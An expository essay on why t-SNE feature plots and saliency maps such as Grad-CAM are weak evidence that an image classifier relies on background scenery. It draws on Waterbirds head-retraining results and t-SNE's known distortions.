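# Feature-space plots and saliency maps as evidence of what an image classifier relies on

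## What it means to say that a classifier relies on the background

An image classifier is a neural network that predicts which object a photograph shows. When someone swaps the background behind the object, two visualizations of the classifier often change. Points move in the t-SNE plot, a scatter plot of the network's internal descriptions of photographs, and heatmaps of the regions that supposedly mattered to the prediction spread beyond the object. Researchers then conclude that the classifier's decision depends on the background.

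Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) reason in this way in *ObjectCompose*, using photographs whose backgrounds they had repainted with an image generator. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) reason similarly in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, taking clusters in a t-SNE plot, alongside accuracy figures, as a sign that cues such as the background have "a high impact on the classification result". The pictures could be poor evidence for these conclusions even if the conclusions are true. Feature-space plots and saliency maps draw on different stages of the network's computation, so following a photograph through the network helps to explain why.

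### From pixels to a predicted class

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, typically 224 pixels on a side. A convolutional network slides small filters over these grids. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. The results form an *activation map*, a grid whose numbers are large where the filter's pattern occurs and, once the network has set negative values to zero, small or zero elsewhere. Later layers apply their filters to the maps of earlier layers, so each cell in their maps depends on a wider patch of the photograph. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. The network averages each map into a single number. These 2,048 averages, computed just before the network's last layer, are the image's *features*.

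The last layer is the *head*. It holds a row of weights for each class, one weight per feature. To score a class *c*, the network multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

logit of *c* = *w*<sub>c</sub> · *z* + *b*<sub>c</sub>

where *z* is the list of features. The score is called a *logit*. A further formula turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class is simply the one with the largest logit. The *margin* of a class is its logit minus the logit of its closest rival, and it is positive exactly when the network predicts that class. Suppose a network scores a duck on a pond at 7.0 for "waterbird" and 4.0 for "landbird". The margin of "waterbird" is 3.0. If someone paints a forest over the pond and the scores become 5.5 and 4.5, the margin drops to 1.0 and the answer stays the same.

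An *embedding plot*, of which the t-SNE plot is the best-known kind, uses the features of a set of images to give each image two coordinates. The researcher then colours the points by class or by background. The coordinates don't depend on the head or the logits. Two networks that differ only in their heads have the same features, so they would produce the same plot however differently they classify the images.

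A *saliency map* is computed from a trained network, one image and one class. Each pixel gets a score, and software overlays the scores on the photograph as a heatmap. Grad-CAM, the method behind most of the heatmaps in this debate, builds its map from activation maps and does take the head into account. But it uses only one image, with whatever background that image has, and doesn't compare the object's class score there with the score the same object would get against a different background.

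### Encoding, importance and reliance

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about a model's inner workings be falsifiable. They repeat an older complaint that people often use heatmaps to build intuition without stating anything a test could refute. The statement "The model looks at the background" has this defect, and it mixes three claims that each need their own test.

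A model *encodes* the background if someone can identify the background from the model's features. The usual test is a probe, a simple second classifier trained to predict the background from those features. If the probe beats chance on images it was not trained on, the model encodes the background. The test images should show every kind of object equally often on every background, because otherwise the probe can predict "water" from features of the duck. Saying that a model encodes the background is a weak claim. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, states that a successful probe offers "no evidence for or against the actual use of this information".

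A network can encode the background without using it. For example, a network might have one activation map that responds to the bodies of birds and another that responds to water, with a head that gives the water feature a weight of zero for every class. A probe could detect the water perfectly, but replacing the pond with a forest would change none of the logits. A Grad-CAM map would multiply the water map by zero and leave the pond blank. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a related example, a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit stores the sum of the first two, another stores the third, and a middle unit stores the total of all three. The output uses only the middle unit. A probe recovers the sum of the first two numbers from the first unit without error, but deleting that unit doesn't change the output, which still depends on those two numbers through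 the middle unit. So even when a model uses some piece of information, a probe may find it in a place that doesn't affect the output.

Real networks come close to the two-map case. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenery so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached only 74.9% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers then kept the feature-computing part of the network unchanged and replaced the head with one trained on a small set of images with the four combinations in equal numbers. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. Each image's features were the same as before, so the network still encoded the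 background equally well, but it relied on the background much less, though probably still to some extent. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks keep misleading cues in their features even after they have learned the proper ones well.

The second claim is that a saliency map *assigns importance* to the background, meaning that more than a stated share of its score falls outside the outline of the object. Testing this requires the outline and a threshold chosen beforehand. Le and colleagues use a similar measure for single features. They keep only the hottest region of a heatmap and compute what fraction of it lies on the background. The test result describes one saliency method applied to one model and one image, and a different method may give a different result for the same model and image.

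*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that a saliency map can mark part of an image as important when the network neither encodes it nor relies on it. The researchers trained a network on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, after fixing at zero the weights that carry the lowest part of the last activation maps forward. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the output. The network still classified reasonably well, with the right answer among its top five guesses for 87.0% of the validation images. The researchers then gave it composite images with one animal in the cut-off band and another of the same class above. Grad-CAM still highlighted the band, where the map's strength, measured as the square root of the summed squares, averaged about 23% of its strength over the whole image.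 The band held an animal rather than scenery, but Grad-CAM can highlight a disconnected background in the same way. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) had already traced the fault to a step in which Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole map.

Finally, a model *relies on* the background if changing only the background changes its output. One can test this by making two images with identical object pixels and different backgrounds, running both, and comparing the logits. This definition follows the common view of causation that Bell and Wang (2024) describe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, in which one variable causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. They point out that researchers who have only a fixed set of training data cannot intervene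 on the world that produced it. Intervening on a trained network's input is much easier, since anyone can edit the input and run the network again. But changing only the background is hard, because a careless edit also alters the object's edges or lighting.

A classifier can rely on the background even when a probe cannot recover the background from its features and the heatmap stays on the object, though a full example has to be contrived. Suppose the last convolutional layer responds only at the position of the bird. One feature map activates there when bird and scenery match (a duck on water, a sparrow on land), the other activates when they clash, and the head turns a match into "waterbird" and a clash into "landbird". Every swap of the background then flips the classifier's answer. On a balanced set of images, however, a probe can learn from the features only whether bird and scenery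 match, so it can guess the background no better than chance, and the heatmap covers only the bird. Such a network would be useless in practice, but cells in the deep layers of ordinary networks also draw on pixels far from their own position, so a heatmap confined to the object does not show that the classifier ignores the background. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a similar problem with HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose. It correctly gave no score to the cut-off band, but its zeros covered 61% of the image, including a large area that could affect the output.

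The head computes the logits from the features alone, so if a new background changes the logits, it must have changed the features. The argument from the t-SNE plot depends on the reverse inference, from changed features to changed logits, which does not follow because the features can change without changing the logits.

### One image or many

In the duck example, replacing the pond with a forest cut the margin from 3.0 to 1.0 but did not change the predicted class. By the definition above, the network relied on the pond for that image, although a count of changed predictions would not include this case. Anyone who reports reliance therefore has to say whether they measured a logit, a margin or the predicted class.

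Anyone who claims that a classifier relies on the background also has to say whether they mean for one image or for images in general. If changing the background flips the predicted label of a single photograph, that establishes reliance for that photograph, which may be atypical. An average over thousands of photographs describes the model's general behavior, but it can hide what happens in each case. If changing the backgrounds corrects ten predictions and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions have changed. Changes in margin can cancel in the same way unless their absolute values are averaged.

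*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) groups a dataset's images by background and lists the classes that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, most often predicts for each group. When the background contains railway tracks, CLIP often predicts "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the labelled object has nothing to do with trains. This is strong evidence that CLIP relies on the background on average. It is weaker evidence than swapping backgrounds would provide, because the groups contain different objects, and it doesn't show which individual predictions were due to the tracks.

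### Shortcuts, and context that helps

People ask whether a classifier relies on the background mainly because the background can be a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance on images where position no longer predicted shape.

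The ordinary way of testing a classifier cannot show whether it relies on the background. Researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so a cue that is common in one is also common in the other. In the Waterbirds dataset, the rule "water means waterbird" scores 95% on a test set with the same mix as the training set, even though it uses no information about the birds. It scores 50% when each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water, and zero on the mismatched pairs alone. A network that recognises birds and one that recognises water can therefore score similarly until they are tested on mismatched images, such as a duck on a lawn.

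Relying on the background can also cause errors outside bird classification. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs in the scan, such as a metal token that staff placed on the patient, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

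Reliance on the background is not in itself a fault. Cows stand in fields more often than on beaches, so a blurred brown shape is more likely to be a cow if it is in a field. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night does not cause the tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that current classifiers were roughly 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate without the natural surroundings. Removing this reliance can also reduce accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary images and images with random backgrounds, the network did better on the random backgrounds but slightly worse on the ordinary ones, where the scenery was informative.

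Whether a cue is objectionable depends on who is judging. Bell and Wang surveyed the research literature and found four complaints behind the phrase "spurious correlation": the cue is irrelevant to the task, it does not carry over to new data, a person would not use it, or it does social harm. All four arguably apply to the metal token. Water behind a duck is harder to object to. Experiments on the network alone cannot settle the matter because, as Oh and Jin (2026) explain in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, a correct account of what a model relies on does not by itself establish anything about the world. For the duck, we also need to know where the classifier will be used. The same network's reliance on water may help in a survey of wetlands but be a problem in a zoo.

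## Making and reading a t-SNE plot of a model's features

Researchers plot a classifier's features to see whether photographs that share a background also have similar features. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, so each photograph is a point in 2,048-dimensional space, and a two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances between such points. t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), doesn't preserve most of the distances but is designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it.

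A researcher might take 500 photographs of birds and make a second version of each with a new background, giving 1,000 images in all. Suppose the originals form one cluster in the t-SNE plot and the altered versions form another, with white space between them. Whether this shows that the new backgrounds changed the features a great deal depends on how t-SNE produces clusters and gaps.

### How t-SNE places the points

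The algorithm starts from *d*<sub>ij</sub>, the distance between images *i* and *j* in feature space. For each image *i*, it converts the distances to all the other images into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*<sub>j|i</sub> = exp(−*d*<sub>ij</sub>² / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ<sub>k≠i</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>ik</sub>² / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²)

This is the probability of picking image *j* as the neighbour of image *i* if the choice followed a bell curve centred on *i*. The width of the curve, σ<sub>i</sub>, determines how many images have a non-negligible chance of being picked. Each image needs its own width, because a width that suits a crowded region would leave an image in a sparse region with a single neighbour.

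The user sets these widths indirectly by choosing the *perplexity*, which is defined for each image as

perplexity = 2<sup>H</sup>, where *H* = −Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j|i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>j|i</sub>

If an image's probability were split equally among 30 others, with none for the rest, its perplexity would be exactly 30. Real probabilities decrease gradually, so perplexity is a smoothed count of neighbours. The user picks one perplexity for the whole plot, and the software searches for the σ<sub>i</sub> that gives each image that perplexity.

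One image can be a close neighbour of another without the reverse being true, so the algorithm averages the two conditional probabilities and divides by the number of images, *n*: *p*<sub>ij</sub> = (*p*<sub>j|i</sub> + *p*<sub>i|j</sub>) / 2*n*. Every image, even an outlier, therefore has at least 1/(2*n*) of the total probability.

The algorithm also needs a probability for each pair of points on the page. If *r*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between the two points in the plot, that probability is

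*q*<sub>ij</sub> = (1 + *r*<sub>ij</sub>²)<sup>−1</sup> / Σ<sub>k≠l</sub> (1 + *r*<sub>kl</sub>²)<sup>−1</sup>

This curve, a Student t-distribution, falls off far more slowly than the bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a page has too little room to preserve all the distances in a high-dimensional space. For example, 11 points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. With a bell curve for both the feature space and the page, the many moderately distant images would crowd together in the middle of the plot. The t-distribution lets them sit much further apart, so some of the white space between clusters comes from the choice of curve.

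The algorithm then moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions:

KL = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *p*<sub>ij</sub> log(*p*<sub>ij</sub> / *q*<sub>ij</sub>)

t-SNE penalises separating neighbours much more than bringing together images that are not neighbours. A pair of neighbours with *p* = 0.01 that the plot moves apart to *q* = 0.001 adds 0.023 to the sum. A pair of non-neighbours with *p* = 0.001 that the plot brings together at *q* = 0.01 subtracts 0.002. This second mistake is penalised only indirectly, because the *q* values must add up to 1 and a larger *q* for this pair leaves less for true neighbours. Minimising the sum therefore tends to preserve neighbourhoods but allows large errors in the distances between images that are not neighbours.

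In the original method, the points start at random positions very close together. At every step, two points attract each other if the plot understates their similarity and repel each other if it overstates it. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every *p*<sub>ij</sub> by 4, which gathers the points into tight clumps that can still move past each other. They called this *early exaggeration*. The sum has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots. The method doesn't use class or background labels.

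### Choices to make before running it

A plot meant to support a claim about classification should normally use the layer just before the head. Earlier layers respond to differences in colour and texture that later layers may discard, so a shift in their features may never reach the head. Their features also depend on position. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs 100,352 numbers per image before averaging, and moving a bird a few grid cells to the left changes many of them. A plot of an earlier layer can help find where in the network the scenery is still distinguishable, but its caption should name the layer.

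The next decision is how to scale the features. Because t-SNE works with squared distances, a feature that ranges from 0 to 10 counts a hundred times as much as one that ranges from 0 to 1. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn that changing the units of individual features can strongly affect the geometry. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation stops a few strong features from dominating, but it also magnifies features that hardly vary, including ones to which the head gives almost no weight. Cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of features, so it ignores any change in their overall strength. If a new background weakened all the features by a fifth, the cosine distance between the original and altered versions would be zero, although the logits would change. Raw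 distances are a reasonable default for ResNet features, with one alternative as a check. Originals and altered versions need the same scaling, because standardising each set separately would subtract each set's own average and so remove the average shift that the plot was supposed to reveal.

Many pipelines then shorten the list of features with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction in feature space along which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 such directions, which sped up the computation and suppressed some noise. Speed matters less now that software can handle millions of points. PCA ranks directions only by variance, so if the new backgrounds shift the features along a low-variance direction, PCA may drop that direction and hide the shift.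 If PCA drops mostly noise, the shift will look more prominent. Researchers who use PCA should state how much of the variance the retained directions hold, and should also make the plot without PCA when that share is low.

Typical perplexities lie between 5 and 50. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 40 and described t-SNE's predecessor as fairly robust to the choice. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a 2019 tutorial for biologists, warns that plots may show very different numbers of clusters at different perplexities. If the data include 20 repainted versions of each photograph and the perplexity is 15, each version's neighbourhood can consist entirely of other versions of the same photograph. The plot then breaks into one clump per photograph, regardless of how the model represents species or scenery. It is worth plotting at least three perplexities, one of them well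 above the number of versions.

The starting positions of the points mostly affect the large-scale layout. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, point out that after a random start, the positions of clusters relative to one another are meaningless. Starting from the first two principal components tends to give a more faithful layout and makes the run easier to reproduce, but the distances between clusters are still unreliable.

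### Running originals and altered images together

t-SNE provides no formula for placing a new image in an existing plot. It only finds positions for the images in the run, and each run can rotate, mirror or rearrange the result. If a researcher embeds the originals in one run and the altered versions in another, nearly every point will appear to have moved. The same would happen with two runs on identical images and different random starts. All 1,000 images therefore belong in one run, with a thin line joining the two versions of each photograph.

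Running t-SNE on the original and altered images together can change how the originals are arranged, because an added image can displace other images' nearest neighbours. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) drew 400 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to almost every point than any other point is, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. Images with a plain grey background might conceivably have a similar effect if their features are close to the average. Comparing the joint plot with a plot of the originals alone shows whether adding the altered images has changed how the originals are arranged.

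The researcher then needs to repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running the method several times and keeping the best map, since the aim is to see the structure in the data. That is fair for exploration, but a researcher who shows the run with the cleanest split between backgrounds as evidence that the features separate by background has picked the run for the result it shows. If only one plot fits in the paper, the researcher can show the run with the lowest KL divergence and put the others in an appendix.

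### How a small difference becomes a wide gap

Even a carefully made plot leaves open how far apart the groups are in feature space. A common measure of this is the *silhouette score*. For one image, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score close to 1 means the groups are far apart compared with their own spread, a score near 0 means they are barely separated, and a negative score means the image is closer to another group than to its own.

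Suppose there are two groups of images, and the squared distance is 1 between any two images in the same group and 9 between images in different groups. The distances are 1 and 3, so every image has a silhouette of (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, and the silhouette falls to 0.04.

| Squared distance within / between groups | Distance within / between groups | Silhouette | How many times likelier a neighbour in the same group is, at σ = 1 |
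|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 9 | 1 / 3 | 0.67 | 55 |
| 101 / 109 | 10.05 / 10.44 | 0.04 | 55 |

The neighbour probabilities have not changed. In the formula for *p*<sub>j|i</sub>, adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−100 / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²), which cancels. The search for the right perplexity therefore gives the same σ<sub>i</sub>, and the later steps of t-SNE receive the same input for both datasets.

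Adding one extra feature for each image turns the first dataset into the second. Each new feature has a value of about 7.07 for its own image and zero for all others, so every squared distance grows by 50 + 50. Real features may behave somewhat like this, because each photograph has its own pose, lighting and texture, and these differences, spread over hundreds of features, add a similar amount to every squared distance. If the two groups are the originals and the altered birds, the second row corresponds to a network in which a change of background makes the typical distance only 4% longer. The islands in the plot would look the same as if the distance had tripled.

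Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset, there are others with exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a lower silhouette score. That score can be any chosen fraction of the original, between 0 and 1. They built one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its plot was hard to tell from the original's, although its clusters were much weaker.

The same trick can also produce very different plots from nearly identical data. Suppose we take any two t-SNE plots of the same number of points and add 10,000 to every squared distance in the datasets behind them. A pair of points with a squared distance of 1 in one dataset and 9 in the other now has 10,001 and 10,009, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent, yet each dataset still produces the same plot as before. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed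 the squared distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different plots. They chose the changes deliberately, so random noise of the same size may not change the plot as much. Still, many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances, and their plots deserve particular suspicion.

t-SNE has the opposite effect on outliers, drawing them towards the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the widest straight empty strip between it and all other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (a diameter below 1 counts as 1). They prove that in any finished t-SNE plot of many points this ratio cannot go much above 3.3, whatever the data, and in their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. This happens because even a remote image has a guaranteed share of at least 1/(2*n) of the probability in feature space, so the minimisation pulls its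 point towards the others until the plot gives it a comparable share. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while a plot of the first two principal components kept most of them apart. For the same reason, a repainted photograph that came out as nonsense could have features unlike those of any real image and still appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

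These results show only what is possible, so they don't prove that any particular published plot is misleading. Reducing the data with PCA first also breaks the exact cancellation, because PCA discards some of the features that added the constant. But when Bergam and colleagues used PCA first on two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, they could still make datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

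### What t-SNE gets right

t-SNE does find strong clusters. As Bergam and colleagues recount, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that if the data consist of sufficiently well-separated, roughly round clusters, t-SNE will show them as separate clusters. The version by Arora and colleagues also covers a broad family of other single-peaked clouds. The indifference to added constants has a good side, too. If every photograph carries a lot of individual noise, a method that ignores a constant added to all squared distances can bring out a real grouping that plain distances would bury.

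These proofs show that strongly clustered data produces a clustered plot, but a reader has to reason from the plot back to the data. Strictly, the proofs support only one inference in that direction, which is that if the plot shows no clusters, the data did not have clusters of the strongly separated kind that the theorems assume. Weaker but real clusters can be missing from the plot. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), whose study Bergam and colleagues cite, found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to display even after reasonable tuning. So a plot in which original and altered birds mix isn't proof that the network ignores scenery. Cai and Ma (2022) showed that during early exaggeration t-SNE approximately performs a standard clustering method. Drawing on their analysis, Coda and colleagues warn that this stage can also create false clusters in weakly clustered data unless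 it ends early enough.

Biologists have argued about such plots more than anyone, because they use them to sort cells into types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so badly that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration. They compare the results to data forced into the shape of an elephant. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that this conclusion is based on inadequate measures of quality. They accept that the plots do not preserve distances, but find that they preserve neighbourhoods and classes well enough to be informative about biology.

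Measurements by de Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak, fit both positions. Across four datasets of text, cells and human genomes, t-SNE preserved more of each point's ten nearest neighbours than any of five other methods, while PCA and a related distance-preserving method preserved distances best. Lause and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about exploration. But their defence doesn't support the claim that points moved a long way when the background changed, because that claim depends on distances.

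Many researchers still read the plots this way. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and sorted the uses of such plots into seven tasks. One task is judging how well classes separate, which is common when the aim is to explain a classifier. Earlier experiments they cite found t-SNE poorly suited to this task. They also interviewed 12 researchers who use the plots and eight who study the methods, and they blame the misuse mainly on limited knowledge. Several users considered t-SNE "immune to criticism", so neither authors nor reviewers asked whether it was suitable. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common there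 too.

### PCA and UMAP as alternatives

A plot of the first two principal components is less striking than a t-SNE plot but easier to interpret. PCA gives a fixed formula, so a researcher can compute the two directions from the 500 originals and then add the altered versions without moving any original point. Unlike t-SNE, PCA also guarantees that distances in the plot are no longer than those in feature space, so two groups three units apart in the plot are at least three units apart in the features.

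PCA's weakness is that points that overlap in the plot may be far apart along the third or tenth component. How serious this is depends on the data. In de Bodt and colleagues' examples, the first two components held about 49% of the variance for two sets of cells but only 6.6% for paragraphs of text and 5.8% for human genomes. The percentages belong on the axes, and when they are low, further pairs of components are worth plotting.

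UMAP, the most popular alternative to t-SNE, links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and lays out the resulting network on the page. It pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes clusters tighter. The 2019 tutorial for biologists recommended UMAP over t-SNE for exploration, but UMAP shares most of t-SNE's faults. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cell data and on the impostor dataset, which has much weaker clusters, the clusters looked much the same in both plots, though their positions changed. Adding a single point distorted the plot less than it did with t-SNE. Agreement between a t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot is therefore weak confirmation, and agreement with a PCA plot is stronger.

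### Checks on the original features

De Bodt and colleagues list 20 recommendations for making such plots, including independently testing any hypothesis a plot suggests. They also advise against computing anything further from the two plotted coordinates, because the plot's distortions carry over into the results. The measurements below use the 2,048 features themselves, except in comparisons meant to show what the plot distorted.

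*Nearest neighbours.* One check compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space with its ten nearest in the plot, and averages the share that the two lists have in common. There is no agreed threshold for a good score, because nobody knows the best score achievable on a given dataset. A more informative check counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space belong to its background group, leaving out the other version of the same image. With equal numbers of original and altered birds, chance gives about five. If the count is five or six but the plot shows two clearly separate clusters, the clusters are largely an artefact. A count near ten means that the grouping is real, but does not measure how well separated the groups are. In both rows of the table above, an image's nearest neighbours all come from its own group, so the count is the same even though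 the silhouettes are 0.67 and 0.04.

Paired photographs, each an original and a copy with altered scenery, can show how far changing the scenery moves an image's features. The measure is the distance between the features of the original and the copy, divided by the typical distance between two different photographs of the same species on the same kind of background. If the pairs are 3 units apart and the different photographs are 12 apart, changing the scenery moves an image a quarter as far as replacing it with a photograph of another bird of the same species on a similar background. The image generator may itself shift the features, so a useful baseline is to pass the original through the same generator while keeping its scenery.

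The directions of the shifts are also informative. If 500 shifts of length 3 all point the same way, their average also has length 3, but if they point in unrelated directions, the average has a length of about 0.13. A consistent direction suggests that the network responds to something the new backgrounds share, but it is not evidence that the network's predictions change.

Comparing the silhouette score in the features with the score of the same groups in the plot shows how much t-SNE has exaggerated their separation. The score might be 0.04 in the features and 0.8 in the plot, for example. This comparison is made twice, once with the images grouped by background and once by class. A network can encode the background even when the silhouette in the features is low. In the constructed dataset with squared distances of 101 and 109, a probe could separate the two groups without error, because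 they differ along one direction and the noise in individual images lies along others.

*Variation across seeds.* *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets. To compare two runs, the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one plot to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On others, the plots were almost identical but still wrong. For example, plots of a shapeless three-dimensional cloud of random points looked nearly the same every time, with the same spurious dense and empty patches. Rerunning with different seeds can therefore reveal unreliable patterns, but it can't confirm that a stable pattern is real.

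The researchers suggest disturbing the data before each run, by adding a little noise or leaving some points out. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patterns and, on average, did not harm the plots' quality much. They tested only UMAP at its default settings, but the idea carries over to t-SNE. Anyone using paired photographs should leave out both versions of a bird together, so that every remaining image keeps its partner. Software can also mark where a plot is distorted. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes a package that does this for t-SNE and UMAP.

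## Why a shift in features does not show a shift in the decision

Suppose a t-SNE plot passes all these checks, and the new backgrounds move the birds' features a long way compared with the differences between birds. The classifier may still give every bird nearly the same scores as before, because some changes in the features have little or no effect on the output of its head.

### Which shifts change the margin

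A classifier with two classes, "waterbird" and "landbird", computes one logit for each. Subtracting the second from the first gives

logit of waterbird − logit of landbird = (*w*<sub>water</sub> − *w*<sub>land</sub>) · *z* + *b*<sub>water</sub> − *b*<sub>land</sub>

If a new background changes the features from *z* to *z* + Δ, this difference changes by

(*w*<sub>water</sub> − *w*<sub>land</sub>) · Δ = ‖*w*<sub>water</sub> − *w*<sub>land</sub>‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ

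where the double bars stand for length and θ is the angle between the shift and the difference in weights. A perfectly faithful plot could show the length of the shift. It could not show the angle, because the head plays no part in making the plot.

For example, a network might have only three features, with waterbird weights minus landbird weights equal to (1, 0.2, 0). A photograph of a duck has a margin of 1. The table shows how three shifts would affect that margin.

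| Shift in the features | Length | Change in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 10) | 10.05 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| (0, −6, 0) | 6 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| (−1.1, 0, 0) | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The longest shift has almost no effect on the decision, because nearly all of it lies along the third feature, which has a weight of zero. The other two make the classifier label the duck a landbird, although one of them is only about a ninth as long as the longest. A plot that preserved every distance would make the shift with the least effect the most conspicuous.

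With real heads, features can shift in many ways without changing the decision. The head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 has 1,000 rows of 2,048 weights. Subtracting the first row from each of the others gives 999 differences, and every other difference between two rows is a combination of these. The differences therefore span at most 999 dimensions, so the features can move in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing any margin. A two-class head, like the one for Waterbirds, has only one weight difference, which leaves 2,047 such directions.

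Some networks have more classes than features. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) gives the example of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes, whose head can respond to every direction in feature space. Even in this network, the difference between two classes' scores depends on a single direction, and the features can move in the other 767 without changing it.

These counts don't measure how much of an actual shift is harmless. In 2,048 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given weight difference. But the shifts that backgrounds cause are not random, because training shapes the features and the head together.

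Features can contain a lot of information that the next layer does not use. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines networks trained on unlabelled images with an extra layer that researchers remove after training. If *A* is that layer's weight matrix and *A*<sup>+</sup> its pseudoinverse, the features *h* split into a part that affects the layer's output, *A*<sup>+</sup>*Ah*, and a remainder that does not. On every dataset except ImageNet, the remainder was more useful for later tasks than the layer's output. Classification heads do a different job, so the result applies to them only by analogy, but it suggests that an embedding plot can show real structure that the next layer never uses.

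### The same features with a different head

In the Waterbirds experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a new head raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%, which shows how much accuracy depends on the head. The original training set of about 4,800 images had only about 55 waterbirds over land, and roughly 500 balanced images were enough to train the new head. In a harsher version, the researchers removed every image in which the bird and background were mismatched before training the network. Accuracy on the worst combination was then 31.9%, and a new head trained on balanced images raised it to 89.9%.

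The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds. When the researchers showed networks the same birds on plain grey, one trained on the usual 95% mixture scored 93.7% on its worse class, compared with 94.7% for a network trained with no link between bird and background. They also found that the logits for a whole photograph were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. In Waterbirds, then, the background raises or lowers the logits by a roughly fixed amount whatever the bird is, and the head determines how large that amount is.

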